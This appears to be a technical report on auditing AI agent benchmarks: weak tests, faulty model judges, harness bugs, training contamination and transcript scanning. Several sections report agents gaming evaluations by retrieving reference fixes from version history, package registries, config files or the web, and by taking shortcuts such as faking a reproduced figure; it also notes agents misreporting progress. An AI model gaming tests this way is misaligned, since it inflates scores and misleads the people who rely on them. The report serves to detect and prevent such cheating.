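Some of its functions also barely vary with the inputs. For example, relu(x − 2) is zero whenever x is below 2, so a program that always outputs zero passes if every test input lies between 0 and 1. Zhu and colleagues had a language model look for flaws in generated programs and write extra tests, which they checked by hand. With those tests, the share of correct programs was 31 percentage points lower than KernelBench had reported.

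A grader may also check for a sign of success instead of success itself. An early version of CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, counted one type of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database log, whether or not the database had executed it. This overstated agents' performance by 32.5 points.

### Adding tests to SWE-bench

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of insufficient tests in a public benchmark. It covers two subsets of SWE-bench, Lite and Verified.

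One task requires a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The original test covers only the case where both inputs have gaps. One agent's patch passed, although it raised an error whenever only one input had gaps.

UTBoost looks for such cases in three steps:

1. A language model (GPT-4o) reads the bug report, the original tests and an outline of the code. It picks the files, then the functions, then the lines where new tests belong, and writes the tests.
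2. The new tests run on the reference solution and on every agent patch that passed the original tests.
3. If a patch and the reference solution behave differently, two researchers review the case and decide whether the original tests were too thin.

Yu and colleagues also repaired the parser, the program that reads test results from a log. When a test's name and its result were on different lines, the old parser recorded the wrong name. The repair changed the list of required tests in more than 54% of the tasks in each subset.

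| | SWE-bench Lite (300 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with thin tests | 23 | 26 |
| Wrong patches among those that had passed these tasks | 170 of 599 | 92 of 584 |
| Wrong patches exposed by the repaired parser | 64 | 79 |
| Wrong patches in total, without duplicates | 176 | 169 |
| Leaderboard entries that changed rank | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

(The two subsets overlap, so the number of different tasks with thin tests is 36. An appendix by Zhu and colleagues swaps the two ranking figures.)

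The top ten agents on Verified lost only 0.6 to 1.4 points each, but the leaders were so close that this changed the rankings. Amazon's agent had been ahead of devlo's, but it fell from 55.0% to 53.6% while devlo's fell from 54.2% to 53.6%, leaving them tied.

Thin tests are also hard for people to spot. OpenAI had hired 93 developers to screen the tasks in Verified, and 26 tasks with thin tests still got through. UTBoost's model fees were about $1.60 per task, and the whole study took 300 hours of computing.

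UTBoost's count is probably too low because it needs a patch that already passes, so it couldn't examine the roughly 25% of Lite tasks and 18% of Verified tasks that no agent had solved. The human review matters because UTBoost treats the reference solution as the standard, and a valid fix may behave differently from the reference where the bug report doesn't specify the behavior.

### Model judges that err

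Language models often grade free-text answers, and they can make simple mistakes. One WebArena task is to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes, but the grading model accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53. It also accepted empty replies on tasks where the expected answer was "N/A". Together with loose text matching, these errors inflated WebArena scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points.

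An auditor can test a judge like any other grader. People first label a set of submissions as valid or invalid. The set should include near misses, empty replies and correct answers in unusual wording, and the judge should grade each submission several times. The auditor then records what share of the valid submissions the judge accepts, and what share of the invalid ones. Overall agreement with the human labels can hide a problem, because if 90% of the submissions are valid, a judge that accepts everything agrees with 90% of the labels.

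### How grader errors change scores and rankings

The same two shares determine how far a score is from the truth. If an agent truly succeeds in a share p of its attempts, then

observed rate = p × (share of valid solutions accepted) + (1 − p) × (share of invalid solutions accepted)

Suppose an agent's true success rate p is 50%, and the grader accepts 80% of valid solutions and 5% of invalid ones. The observed success rate is 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 42.5%. For a second agent with a true success rate of 60%, the observed rate is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 50%. The agents truly differ by 10 percentage points, but their observed rates differ by only 7.5.

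If a grader passes 80% of successful attempts and 5% of failed ones, a perfect agent would score 80% and an agent that never succeeds would score 5%. The grader therefore shrinks every gap between success rates to 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 of its true size. Smaller gaps are harder to distinguish from random noise, so detecting one takes roughly 1.8 times as many attempts (1 ÷ 0.75²) as it would with a grader that made no errors.

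The agents' ranking stays correct as long as the grader treats them alike. The grader may not do so if one agent writes solutions that resemble the reference while another solves the same problems in an unusual way.

| | True success | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 60% | 70% | 5% | 44% |
| Agent B | 50% | 90% | 5% | 47.5% |

Agent A is better by 10 points but appears worse by 3.5. Lax grading can also reverse a ranking. Suppose A solves 60% of tasks and B solves 50%. If the grader accepts 80% of both agents' valid solutions, but 5% of A's invalid ones and 25% of B's, then A scores 50% and B scores 52.5%. An auditor should therefore calculate the share of valid solutions accepted and the share of invalid solutions accepted separately for each agent whenever a ranking depends on them.

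It is tempting to run the formula backward and correct the published score:

p = (observed rate − share of invalid accepted) ÷ (share of valid accepted − share of invalid accepted)

Correcting the pass rate for grader errors takes far more controls than most audits have. If the grader accepts 16 of 20 valid solutions, its estimated acceptance rate for valid solutions is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. An observed pass rate of 42.5% could then correspond to a corrected rate anywhere from 43% to 71%, even if the share of invalid solutions the grader accepts is known exactly. The control solutions may also differ from what agents submit. Repairing the grader and rescoring the saved submissions is usually safer.

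### Searching for weak graders automatically

Handmade wrong solutions cover only the mistakes the auditor thinks of. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an automated system that reads a benchmark's code, looks for ways to get a high score without doing the task, and runs each one to see if it works.

The system has two detectors. One uses 15 language-model scanners that compare a task's requirements with what its tests check. The other uses 12 modules that analyze the code without a language model, for example by tracing where data flows. Both are part of an eight-stage process that ends in a report with suggested fixes.

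The system confirmed 45 weaknesses across 13 widely used benchmarks and rated all 13 benchmarks "critical" for risk. False alarms should be rare because each weakness came with a working demonstration. These figures don't measure how often real agents exploited the weaknesses.

The Berkeley researchers also report that the detectors found all 50 faults in a catalog of known faults. The researchers had kept improving the detectors until they found every one, so this result doesn't measure how sensitive the detectors are on new benchmarks. Some of the faults involve answers that agents can reach during a run, and these faults need their own tests.

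### Repeated grading and environment health

Grading one saved submission many times shows whether the verdict depends on chance, and it requires no new agent run. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, has tests with fixed time limits, so a slow machine can turn a pass into a fail. Five gradings are often too few. If a test randomly fails a valid solution one time in ten, the chance of seeing at least one false failure is 41% with five gradings and 88% with 20. Kirgis and colleagues recommend saving the grader's input, rubric and decision in the log, which helps auditors find out why two verdicts differ.

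The environment health check looks for attempts that failed for reasons unrelated to the agent, like a crashed container or a failed login. *Benchmarks as Software* found that these made up about 27% of all attempts in the Terminal-Bench runs it analyzed, and excluded them before calculating results. Counting them as agent failures would have given an agent that passed half of its working attempts a score of 36.5% instead of 50%.

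Timeouts need different treatment, because an agent that ran out of time may already have finished the task. The same researchers graded whatever state the agent had left behind, and 11.8% of the timed-out attempts passed. A harness that automatically scores timeouts as zero would have wrongly failed all of these.

### Attempts that never reached the grader

A sound grader is no use if the harness doesn't call it. Liu found this fault and several others in HAL and the τ²-bench leaderboard, using only their published files.

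HAL ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks under two scaffolds, one written for the benchmark (Tool-Calling) and one general-purpose (Generalist). On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower. A reader could easily conclude that a general-purpose agent performs worse on specialized work.

But τ-bench calculates a grade only when the conversation formally ends. This happens if the agent uses a tool that ends it, such as a transfer to a human, or if the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often finished its work, sent one closing message and exited. The simulated customer usually didn't answer that message with the stop signal, so the grader didn't run and the harness stored a score of zero. The harness graded 98% of Tool-Calling's attempts but only 51% of the Generalist's.

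Liu replayed the recorded actions and graded the remaining attempts under the benchmark's own rule. The Generalist's score rose from 30% to 43%, and the two scaffolds tied overall. Most of the gain came from tasks that only require reading the database, where an agent can pass by leaving it unchanged. The do-nothing flaw therefore inflates the corrected scores of both scaffolds. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist's score rose from 28% to 33%, and it had made the required change in all 23 newly passing attempts.

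The results for individual models are less clear. The Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, compared with eight before, and some of the remaining gaps are too small to interpret.

A separate team encountered a similar rule in τ²-bench. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a controller that decides whether an agent should act or hand a case to a human. In the test, it chose the handoff in all 6,771 decisions, so it looked as if it had learned nothing. But the researchers had cut the test conversations short, and the evaluator would score these conversations only if they ended in a handoff. The researchers concluded that the result could not be used to judge the controller.

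### Wrong costs and misattributed actions

HAL also reports the cost of each run. Its harness logs model calls with a tracing library, which can record one call twice, once for the outer software layer and once for the request inside it. HAL added up every entry, so the reported cost was exactly double the actual cost in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run was listed at $149.98 when the agent had spent $74.99, and either figure is plausible for 50 airline tasks. Because only some costs were doubled, the cheaper of two agents can look more expensive.

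HAL's transcripts can also lead reviewers to credit the agent with work that the grader did. The grader replays the reference solution in the agent's environment to work out what the final database should look like. The environment adds every action to a single list, which HAL saved as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of these, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record contains the complete reference solution.

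### Regrading old attempts

After repairing a grader, an auditor will want to rescore the saved attempts. Liu's tests on τ²-bench show that this can go wrong too:

- **Banking.** Release 1.0.1 corrected the grading and announced that old and new scores weren't comparable. The correction still moved one model, Gemini 3 Flash, from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
- **Airline.** The 14 changed tasks in release 1.0.0 flipped the verdict on 77 of 800 saved attempts, some in each direction. The release notes listed the changes but didn't warn that scores were no longer comparable.
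- **Telecom.** The regrading program failed to recognize the agent in four files and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The program warned about individual calls but raised no error and printed the scores as usual.

A regraded score should never appear in the same column as a score from the old grader. The auditor should also read a sample of the verdicts that changed, especially if they all changed in the same direction.

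### Checks on the harness

Liu proposes several checks, most of which take only a few lines of code:

| Check | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|
| Report the share of attempts that reached the grader | Ungraded attempts stored as failures |
| Add up only the outermost record of each model call, and print the ratio between the full total and this one | Double-counted costs, which give a ratio of up to 2 |
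| Label every recorded action as the agent's, the simulated user's or the grader's | Grader actions in the agent's record |
| State the grader and task version beside each score, and list every verdict that a regrade changes | Comparisons between scores from different graders |
| Stop a regrade if too many replayed tool calls return something new | An environment rebuilt incorrectly |
| Put a list of known errors inside the published dataset | Corrections that never reach people who download the files |

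The last check matters because published numbers often remain uncorrected after a fault is found. HAL's maintainers reproduced all three HAL errors and added notices to the leaderboard, dated October 5, 2026. The archived files are unchanged. As of November 3, HAL had not recalculated the costs, and the fix for the telecom fault was still waiting for approval.

Liu expects similar faults on other leaderboards, because most are built the same way, but has examined only these two. An auditor's own code also needs controls. Liu's first count classified 73 Generalist attempts as ungraded when the harness had graded them, and Liu later published a correction. For the corrected version, Liu reran the grader on all 1,951 attempts that already had a grade, and it reproduced every grade.

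## Testing for contamination and access to answers

Suppose an agent passes the invoice task with a patch identical to the author's. The agent may have seen the patch in training, which is contamination, or it may have found the answer during the run, for example in the container's version history. The score is the same either way, but the two causes need different tests and remedies.

Contamination depends on the model, and the usual remedy is to replace the tasks. Answer access depends on the environment, so closing a route protects the suite against all models at once. Answer access can also affect tasks that are newer than the model, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) points out. (CAISI calls it "solution contamination", which is easy to confuse with contamination in training.)

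### Task dates and training cutoffs

The easiest test for contamination compares the date a solution became public with the model's training cutoff, which is the date of the newest material in its training data. The solution's date matters more than the benchmark's. SWE-bench appeared in 2023, but its tasks are bugs that open-source developers had already fixed in public, so a model could have learned the fixes from those projects without seeing the benchmark.

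A solution older than the model's training cutoff may have been in the training data, but the dates don't show that it was. Exposure is less likely if the solution is newer, though a published cutoff may cover only some of the data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a cutoff of May 2025 for public internet data, but no date for the data it lists from other companies, paid contractors and users who opted in. Only a solution written after the model's release is certain to be absent from its training data.

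### Canary strings and training filters

A canary string is an arbitrary sequence of characters that benchmark authors put in their files so that AI developers can find those files and leave them out of training. An auditor can check that every file containing a task or answer has the string, and can ask the model to complete it. If the model completes the string, it was trained on some document containing it, but that document may have come from another benchmark that uses the same string. A model that can't complete it may still have been trained on copies of the files that lacked the string.

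Anthropic used canary strings as one of three filters on Claude Opus 4.5's training data. Another filter removed documents with at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. The third split documents into overlapping sequences of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and removed any document that shared more than 40% of its sequences with a benchmark. Rephrased questions and solutions from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, still remained in the data.

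Anthropic noticed the problem partly because of a strange answer. One solution ended by adding 27,903 and 32,768, which is 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer to the question. A correct answer after incorrect reasoning suggests memorization. In a coding transcript, a similar sign would be a patch that uses an unusual function name the agent never looked up.

### Prompting for verbatim recall

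A more direct test is to ask the model for task details that it shouldn't know. OpenAI automated this for SWE-bench Verified. For each task, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, reference patch and tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information the answer contained. When the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. People then reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

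All three models reproduced the reference patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks, and its published examples vary in strength:

- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only the ID `django__django-11099`. It returned details of the description and the changed line of code, with the correct line numbers. This is hard to explain without memorization.
- **GPT-5.2** received a phrase from another task's description and produced the condition that the fix had added, `if username is None or password is None`. A good programmer might guess such a short condition.
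- **Claude Opus 4.5** quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. The fix had deleted those lines, so they were also in the library's older public code. The answer shows that the model had seen Astropy, but not necessarily the fix or the benchmark.

Verbatim recall can prove that the model saw particular text, but not how much that raised its score, because the model might have solved the task anyway. A failure to recall doesn't prove that the model never saw the text, since different questions might have elicited it. An auditor should also run the procedure on tasks written after the model's release. If the judge reports strong contamination on these tasks, the questioner is leaking answers or the model is guessing well.

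### Comparing old tasks with fresh or rewritten ones

Measuring the effect of contamination requires comparing a model's scores with its scores on equally hard tasks that it can't have seen. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reports that four leading models score much lower on its benchmark than on SWE-bench Verified. The new benchmark uses code chosen to be unfamiliar to models, but its tasks are also harder, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of contamination.

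A model trained before either set of tasks existed can help separate contamination from a difference in difficulty. Suppose it scores 50% on the old set and 45% on the fresh one, so the fresh set is about 5 points harder for it. A newer model, trained after the old tasks became public, scores 80% and 60%. Difficulty explains perhaps 5 points of its 20-point gap, and contamination might explain the other 15. This suggests contamination but doesn't prove it, because the newer model may instead be better at the kind of work in the old set.

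Rewriting the old tasks avoids the need for a second set. The auditor keeps the bug but rewords the description and renames functions and files, so a memorized patch no longer fits. The reference solution, with the names updated, must still pass, and someone should check that the new description hasn't lost a necessary detail. A drop in the score suggests that the model relied on memorized text. If the score doesn't drop, the model may still remember the idea behind the fix, which rewording doesn't change.

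### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to remove unfair tasks from SWE-bench. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI excluded a task if any one of them raised a serious objection. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

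In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures were the models' fault, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

| Problem | Share of the 138 tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
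| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check behavior that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that a model often failed, where unfair tests are more likely. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share may be higher, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362.

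One flawed task had the same fault as the invoice task. Its tests import a function, `get_annotation`, that the description never mentions. Another came from a patch that fixed three bugs in the mathematics library SymPy. The description covered only one of the bugs, but the tests checked all three.

Unfair tests also increase the advantage of a contaminated model, because a model that has memorized the original fix can meet requirements missing from the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't mention. The model's reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of the Django web framework had introduced it, both recalled from training. On a 500-task benchmark, 31 tasks make up 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the six months of progress. But OpenAI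 doesn't say how many of the 31 solutions depended on memorization.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on February 23, 2026, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In its recall test, OpenAI had found fewer and weaker signs of contamination for SWE-Bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete reference patch. OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation because so many of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

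### Where agents find answers during a run

To test whether an agent can access the answer, an auditor opens the environment with the agent's permissions and searches all files for the expected answer or distinctive lines of the reference solution. This finds many leaks, but the auditor has to search version history with separate commands because it stores old and future versions in compressed form.

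| Place | What agents have found there | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | A later commit (a saved change) that contains the fix | All branches and tags, the log of earlier positions, and leftover objects |
| Build folders and installed packages | A finished copy of the code to be written | Every copy of the project in the container |
| Neighboring source folders | The same function in working form | Folders outside the one the agent should edit |
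| Configuration files | The secret string that solves the task | Every file that the agent can read |
| Package registries | A newer release with the bug already fixed | Which versions the agent can install |
| Websites | The merged fix, hidden tests or a written walkthrough | The network log |

Most of these cases come from real runs. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes a training method for agents, reports that agents took fixes from version history, a build folder and a parallel source folder. The version history case occurred on SWE-bench itself. CAISI found that agents had read a Cybench answer in a configuration file, and that o3 had installed the latest version of a library to read the corrected code.

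Replacement benchmarks often have the same leaks as the originals. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* notes that agents had access to future commits first in SWE-bench and then in SWE-Bench Pro. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports the same problem in Multi-SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench.

To create the network log, the harness should send all traffic through a proxy that records every address. The auditor then checks the log for code hosts, search engines and sites that host the benchmark. The log can show that the agent opened a page with the answer, but the auditor needs the transcript to establish that the agent used it. A scanner can search the transcript for this evidence.

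Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a version of the benchmark that tries to close these routes by giving the agent a new history with a single commit and blocking five GitHub addresses. It warns that these fixes may not be comprehensive. The original history remains at a hidden path in the container. Blocking GitHub also doesn't block copies on other sites, so it is safer to allow only approved addresses.

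### Rerunning the same agent with the route closed

When an auditor finds an answer in the environment, a paired rerun can estimate how much it affected the score. The auditor runs the same agent on the same tasks twice, once with the route to the answer open and once with it closed, and keeps the prompts, limits and grader unchanged. Before the second run, the auditor should check that the reference solution passes in the closed environment, because blocking the network to close the route can also break the tests.

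Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks with the route open and 60 with it closed. Fifteen tasks changed from pass to fail, and five changed from fail to pass. The estimated effect is 10 points (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 18.5). If the auditor had used two separate sets of 100 tasks, the interval would run from about −3 to 23, and the drop could easily be chance. Agents' results vary between runs, as the five tasks that changed from fail to pass illustrate, so several attempts per task are better than one.

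In June 2026, Cursor published a study of this kind. Cursor sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer, which competes with several of the models tested. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a strict harness that replaced each project's version history with a single commit and blocked internet access except to package registries.

| Model | Benchmark | Standard harness | Strict harness |
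|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max effort) | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max effort) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max effort) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

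The strict harness also changed the ranking on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. Composer 2.5 scored higher than Opus 4.6 in the standard harness but lower in the strict one.

Cursor also had a language model read Opus 4.8's 731 transcripts on SWE-Bench Pro, and the model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the fix. If those transcripts produced the 87.1% score, about 400 of roughly 637 successes involved retrieval, but the agent solved only about 103 fewer tasks with the routes closed. It could apparently solve around three quarters of the 400 without the answer, so well under 63% of the score seems to have depended on retrieval. Jain gives no error rate for the model that read the transcripts, so the 63% is less certain than the drop in score.

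Cursor has a commercial interest in the result because it promotes its own benchmark, which uses private code. But Cursor's model, Composer, had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro. The numbers may apply less well to other setups because Cursor's copies of the environments predated a fix that removed future commits from SWE-bench, and because agents looked for answers more often when the prompt told them to work without stopping.

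### Legitimate help that a closed route removes

A paired rerun measures the effect of losing everything the closed route provided, not just answers. In CAISI's evaluations, agents used the internet mostly to install software. Some also consulted documentation or looked up the factors of large numbers for cryptography tasks. If the auditor blocks the whole internet, an agent may fail because it can't install a package, and the drop in its score then overstates the effect of access to answers.

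Developers also have legitimate reasons to read version history, such as learning why code was written in a certain way. Cursor's strict harness removed past commits along with future ones. Deleting only the commits made after the task's starting point would be a cleaner test. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on either benchmark, which suggests that it got little legitimate help from these routes. Newer models may use them more, so part of Opus 4.8's 14-point drop could come from losing legitimate help.

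The strict harness may also have left some answers within reach, because it allowed access to package registries, which o3 used to read corrected code in runs logged by CAISI. This could make the drop too small, though another problem could make it too large.

An auditor can narrow down the cause of the lower score with a third run that blocks only the known answers and leaves packages, documentation and past commits available. It also helps to read the transcripts of tasks that changed from pass to fail. If the agent copied the fix in the open run, the later failure is probably due to losing access to the answer. If it spent the closed run trying to install a missing package, the failure is not evidence that it had relied on the answer.

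### How often agents use the answers they can reach

CAISI found much lower rates than Cursor. *Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) describes how CAISI searched its old transcripts with a language-model tool, and people then validated each case of successful cheating. In 0.3% of Cybench and 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified transcripts, agents had passed by finding the answers. Both figures are lower bounds because the tool may have missed cases. Unsuccessful attempts at shortcuts were much more common.

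CAISI's and Cursor's results probably differ for several reasons. They used different benchmarks and detection methods, and CAISI studied older models. Cursor found almost no effect for Opus 4.6 but a large one for Opus 4.8, so a low rate for one model doesn't guarantee a low rate for the next.

Some suites require internet access. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that require web searches, so an evaluator can only block pages that reveal the answers and check the transcripts for any that were missed. After improving its detector, Anthropic found 11 cases in a run of Claude Opus 4.6 where the system had reached an answer in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score to about 85.9%.

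The detector found three more cases in a separate single-agent run. Anthropic marked those answers wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Marking answers wrong takes less work than a rerun, but it assumes that the agent couldn't have found them properly.

Evaluators also have to decide whether attempts that used a leaked answer still count in the total. Suppose 60 of 100 attempts pass, and 10 of the 60 used a leaked answer. Scoring those 10 as failures gives 50%, while dropping them gives 50 out of 90, or 56%. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a study of training for coding agents, gives an attempt zero if the agent is confirmed to have retrieved the answer, and keeps the attempt in the total. This prevents an agent from raising its score by looking up answers to the hardest tasks and having those attempts excluded.

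### Stating what the agent may use

Whether a search counts as cheating depends on what the suite is meant to measure. A programmer would reasonably search the web for an error message, and some evaluations test that skill. Recalling a public fact is also legitimate in many tasks. GPT-5.2's memory of Django's release notes would help a real user upgrading an old website. But on SWE-bench Verified, it helped the model pass a hidden test that other correct solutions would fail.

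CAISI's *Background* page judges these cases by the evaluator's intent, not by whether the model knew it was breaking a rule. This makes sense for measurement, since an innocent lookup can distort a score as much as a deliberate one. It also means the evaluator has to write the intent down, because otherwise agents that interpret a vague rule strictly will score lower than agents that don't.

CAISI's original instructions for CVE-Bench, a suite of attacks on web applications, prohibited agents from looking up any further information about the vulnerability. But CAISI considered it reasonable for an agent to download the target's source code, as a human researcher would. The new rule in CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* lets agents look up the source code but not published analyses or exploit code. CAISI now runs coding evaluations offline, but lets agents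 in cybersecurity evaluations install packages and visit approved sites.

A suite's documentation should specify which websites and package versions the agent may use, how much version history it gets, and whether it may read existing solutions to similar problems. The harness should enforce these limits where it can. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and learned only from other evaluators' published transcripts that they ran it without access.

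## Scanning transcripts automatically

One run of a suite can produce thousands of long transcripts. Auditors therefore search them with scanners, automated checks that each look for one kind of problem. Some scanners search for keywords, but most give a language model the transcript and a question about it.

### What transcripts show

The UK AI Security Institute's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts from the institute's own safety tests, many of them dozens of printed pages long. The review found refusals, faulty tool use and failure patterns typical of particular models. According to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026), one model submitted a refusal instead of attempting the task on about 30% of its tasks. The harness scores a refusal as a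 failure, so a model that declines to attempt a cyberattack appears unable to carry one out.

Kirgis and colleagues collected examples of faults that people had found by reading or scanning transcripts:

| Fault | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A model stops working on a hacking task without explanation | Too low |
| Broken tools | A cybersecurity suite's container lacked some Python packages, and installing them raised the score by 10% | Too low |
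| Conflicting instructions | A benchmark's prompt called for abstaining, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged the agent to return as much as possible | Too low |
| Shortcut | An agent "reproduced" a scientific figure by reading text files instead of running the code | Too high |
| Answer found | Web agents found the benchmark's own dataset online and copied the answers | Too high |

Transcripts also reveal differences between agents that even an accurate pass rate does not show. For example, two agents may fail equally often, but one may refund a customer more than twice the correct amount. The AI Security Institute warns that agents with similar pass rates can also differ in how often they misreport their progress.

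The HAL team collected 21,730 attempts and scanned transcripts from four of its nine benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that the scans exposed a major bug in a scaffold for τ-bench, but only after the team had spent a significant amount running it. Mohl and colleagues describe the bug as a data leak in an agent that received worked examples. Scanning a small trial run first could have saved much of that money.

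### What leaves no trace

A transcript may not show a grading fault. Suppose an agent writes the correct one-line fix for the invoice task and the harness saves only the score. The transcript shows a sensible patch followed by a 0, with no sign that the hidden tests failed to import `_is_empty`. When HAL's harness stored ungraded attempts as zeros, each one looked like an ordinary failure.

Mohl and colleagues reviewed the 30 validity items in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to see which a scanner could check. They considered eleven particularly suitable, such as whether tools stay available and whether the agent is isolated from the answers. For another eleven, transcripts could help but other methods might work better. They excluded the remaining eight. For example, checking whether the grader accepts every valid final state usually requires looking at a database outside the transcript.

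An agent that has the answer may not reveal it. To create test cases, Mohl and colleagues put the reference solution into some agents' instructions and hid that message from the scanners. These agents often worked through the task anyway, and some submitted their own solution and failed. The scanners almost always flagged other agents that were instructed to announce that they knew the answer, but real agents rarely announce this.

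Files and transcripts reveal different problems. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* compared audits with and without transcripts on eight benchmarks. Problems such as a changed environment appeared only with transcripts, while leaks in the test files were mainly visible from the files alone.

### Docent and Inspect Scout

Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, helps people search and summarize large collections of transcripts. A user can also write a rubric in plain language and have a language model apply it to every transcript. HAL used Docent for its scans.

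Inspect Scout is an open-source library that Meridian Labs developed with the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* presents it as a way to learn why agents fail, as well as how often. Scout gathers transcripts into a database, filters out incomplete runs, and applies keyword or language-model scanners. A language-model scanner returns a label and an explanation that cites message numbers, and Scout prompts the model again if the reply has the wrong format. Scout can also compare the labels with a set prepared by people. It reads logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, without converting them.

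Neither tool decides what is worth looking for. Kirgis and colleagues want evaluators to keep responsibility for choosing the questions and refining the rubrics.

### Building a scanner

Kirgis and colleagues give four principles for analyzing transcripts. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, give a more detailed sequence. The two fit together as follows:

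| What the auditor does | Four principles | Seven steps |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one target | 1. Define a validity target | 1. Define the purpose |
| Confirm that the record is complete | 2. Confirm that the essential pieces are present | 2. Prepare a database |
| Read examples | Part of 3 | 3. Explore the logs |
| Write the conditions | 3. Get reliable, human-validated labels | 4. Refine the question; 5. Develop the scanner |
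| Test on held-out labels, then freeze the prompt | Part of 3 | 6. Validate the scanner |
| Compare flags with outcomes | 4. Quantify the link between labels and outcomes | 7. Use the results |

**A scanner should have one target**, because the model can mix up two questions. One of Mohl and colleagues' scanners judged both whether a task was easy to guess and whether the agent had tried to guess, and the model sometimes confused the two. The target also determines which errors matter most. If an auditor is looking for agents that delete a database, the scanner should miss as few cases as possible, since a person can quickly dismiss a false alarm. If the auditor wants to measure how strongly a behavior affects success, false alarms and missed cases can both bias the result.

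**Scanners need a complete record.** A scanner can't determine whether opening a file was cheating without the agent's full instructions. It may also need the reference solution, the grade and the grader's reasons. Summaries are a poor substitute for full transcripts. When researchers added full transcripts to BenchGuard's input for ScienceAgentBench, one model found 11 of the 12 known defects instead of 10. On BIXBench, where they had only summaries, adding them had an inconsistent effect.

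Reading random transcripts shows what a normal attempt looks like. Dubois and colleagues also recommend reading successful attempts with suspiciously few steps, attempts that came close to a message or step limit, and cases where an agent solved a hard task but failed an easy one. Tool output is worth reading too. Error messages in AgentHarm, a test of harmful behavior, contained a folder path with the word "benchmark", from which the agent could have inferred that it was in a test. Researchers discovered this only later.

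**Write the conditions.** The auditor starts with a broad question and narrows it while reading. The result should be a list of conditions that are each necessary for a flag and together sufficient. For copied fixes in the invoice task, the conditions might be:

1. The agent opened a file or commit containing the author's patch.
2. The task's rules did not allow this.
3. The agent's patch repeats distinctive parts of the author's.
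4. The attempt passed.

Looking at the version history doesn't meet these conditions by itself, and neither does writing a similar patch independently.

The auditor should prompt the model to give its explanation before its label and to cite the messages it relied on. Model outputs sometimes describe things that aren't in the transcript, and citations make this easy to check. The auditor may need to split very long transcripts or select only some messages, such as tool calls. This makes it harder to recognize problems whose evidence is spread across the run.

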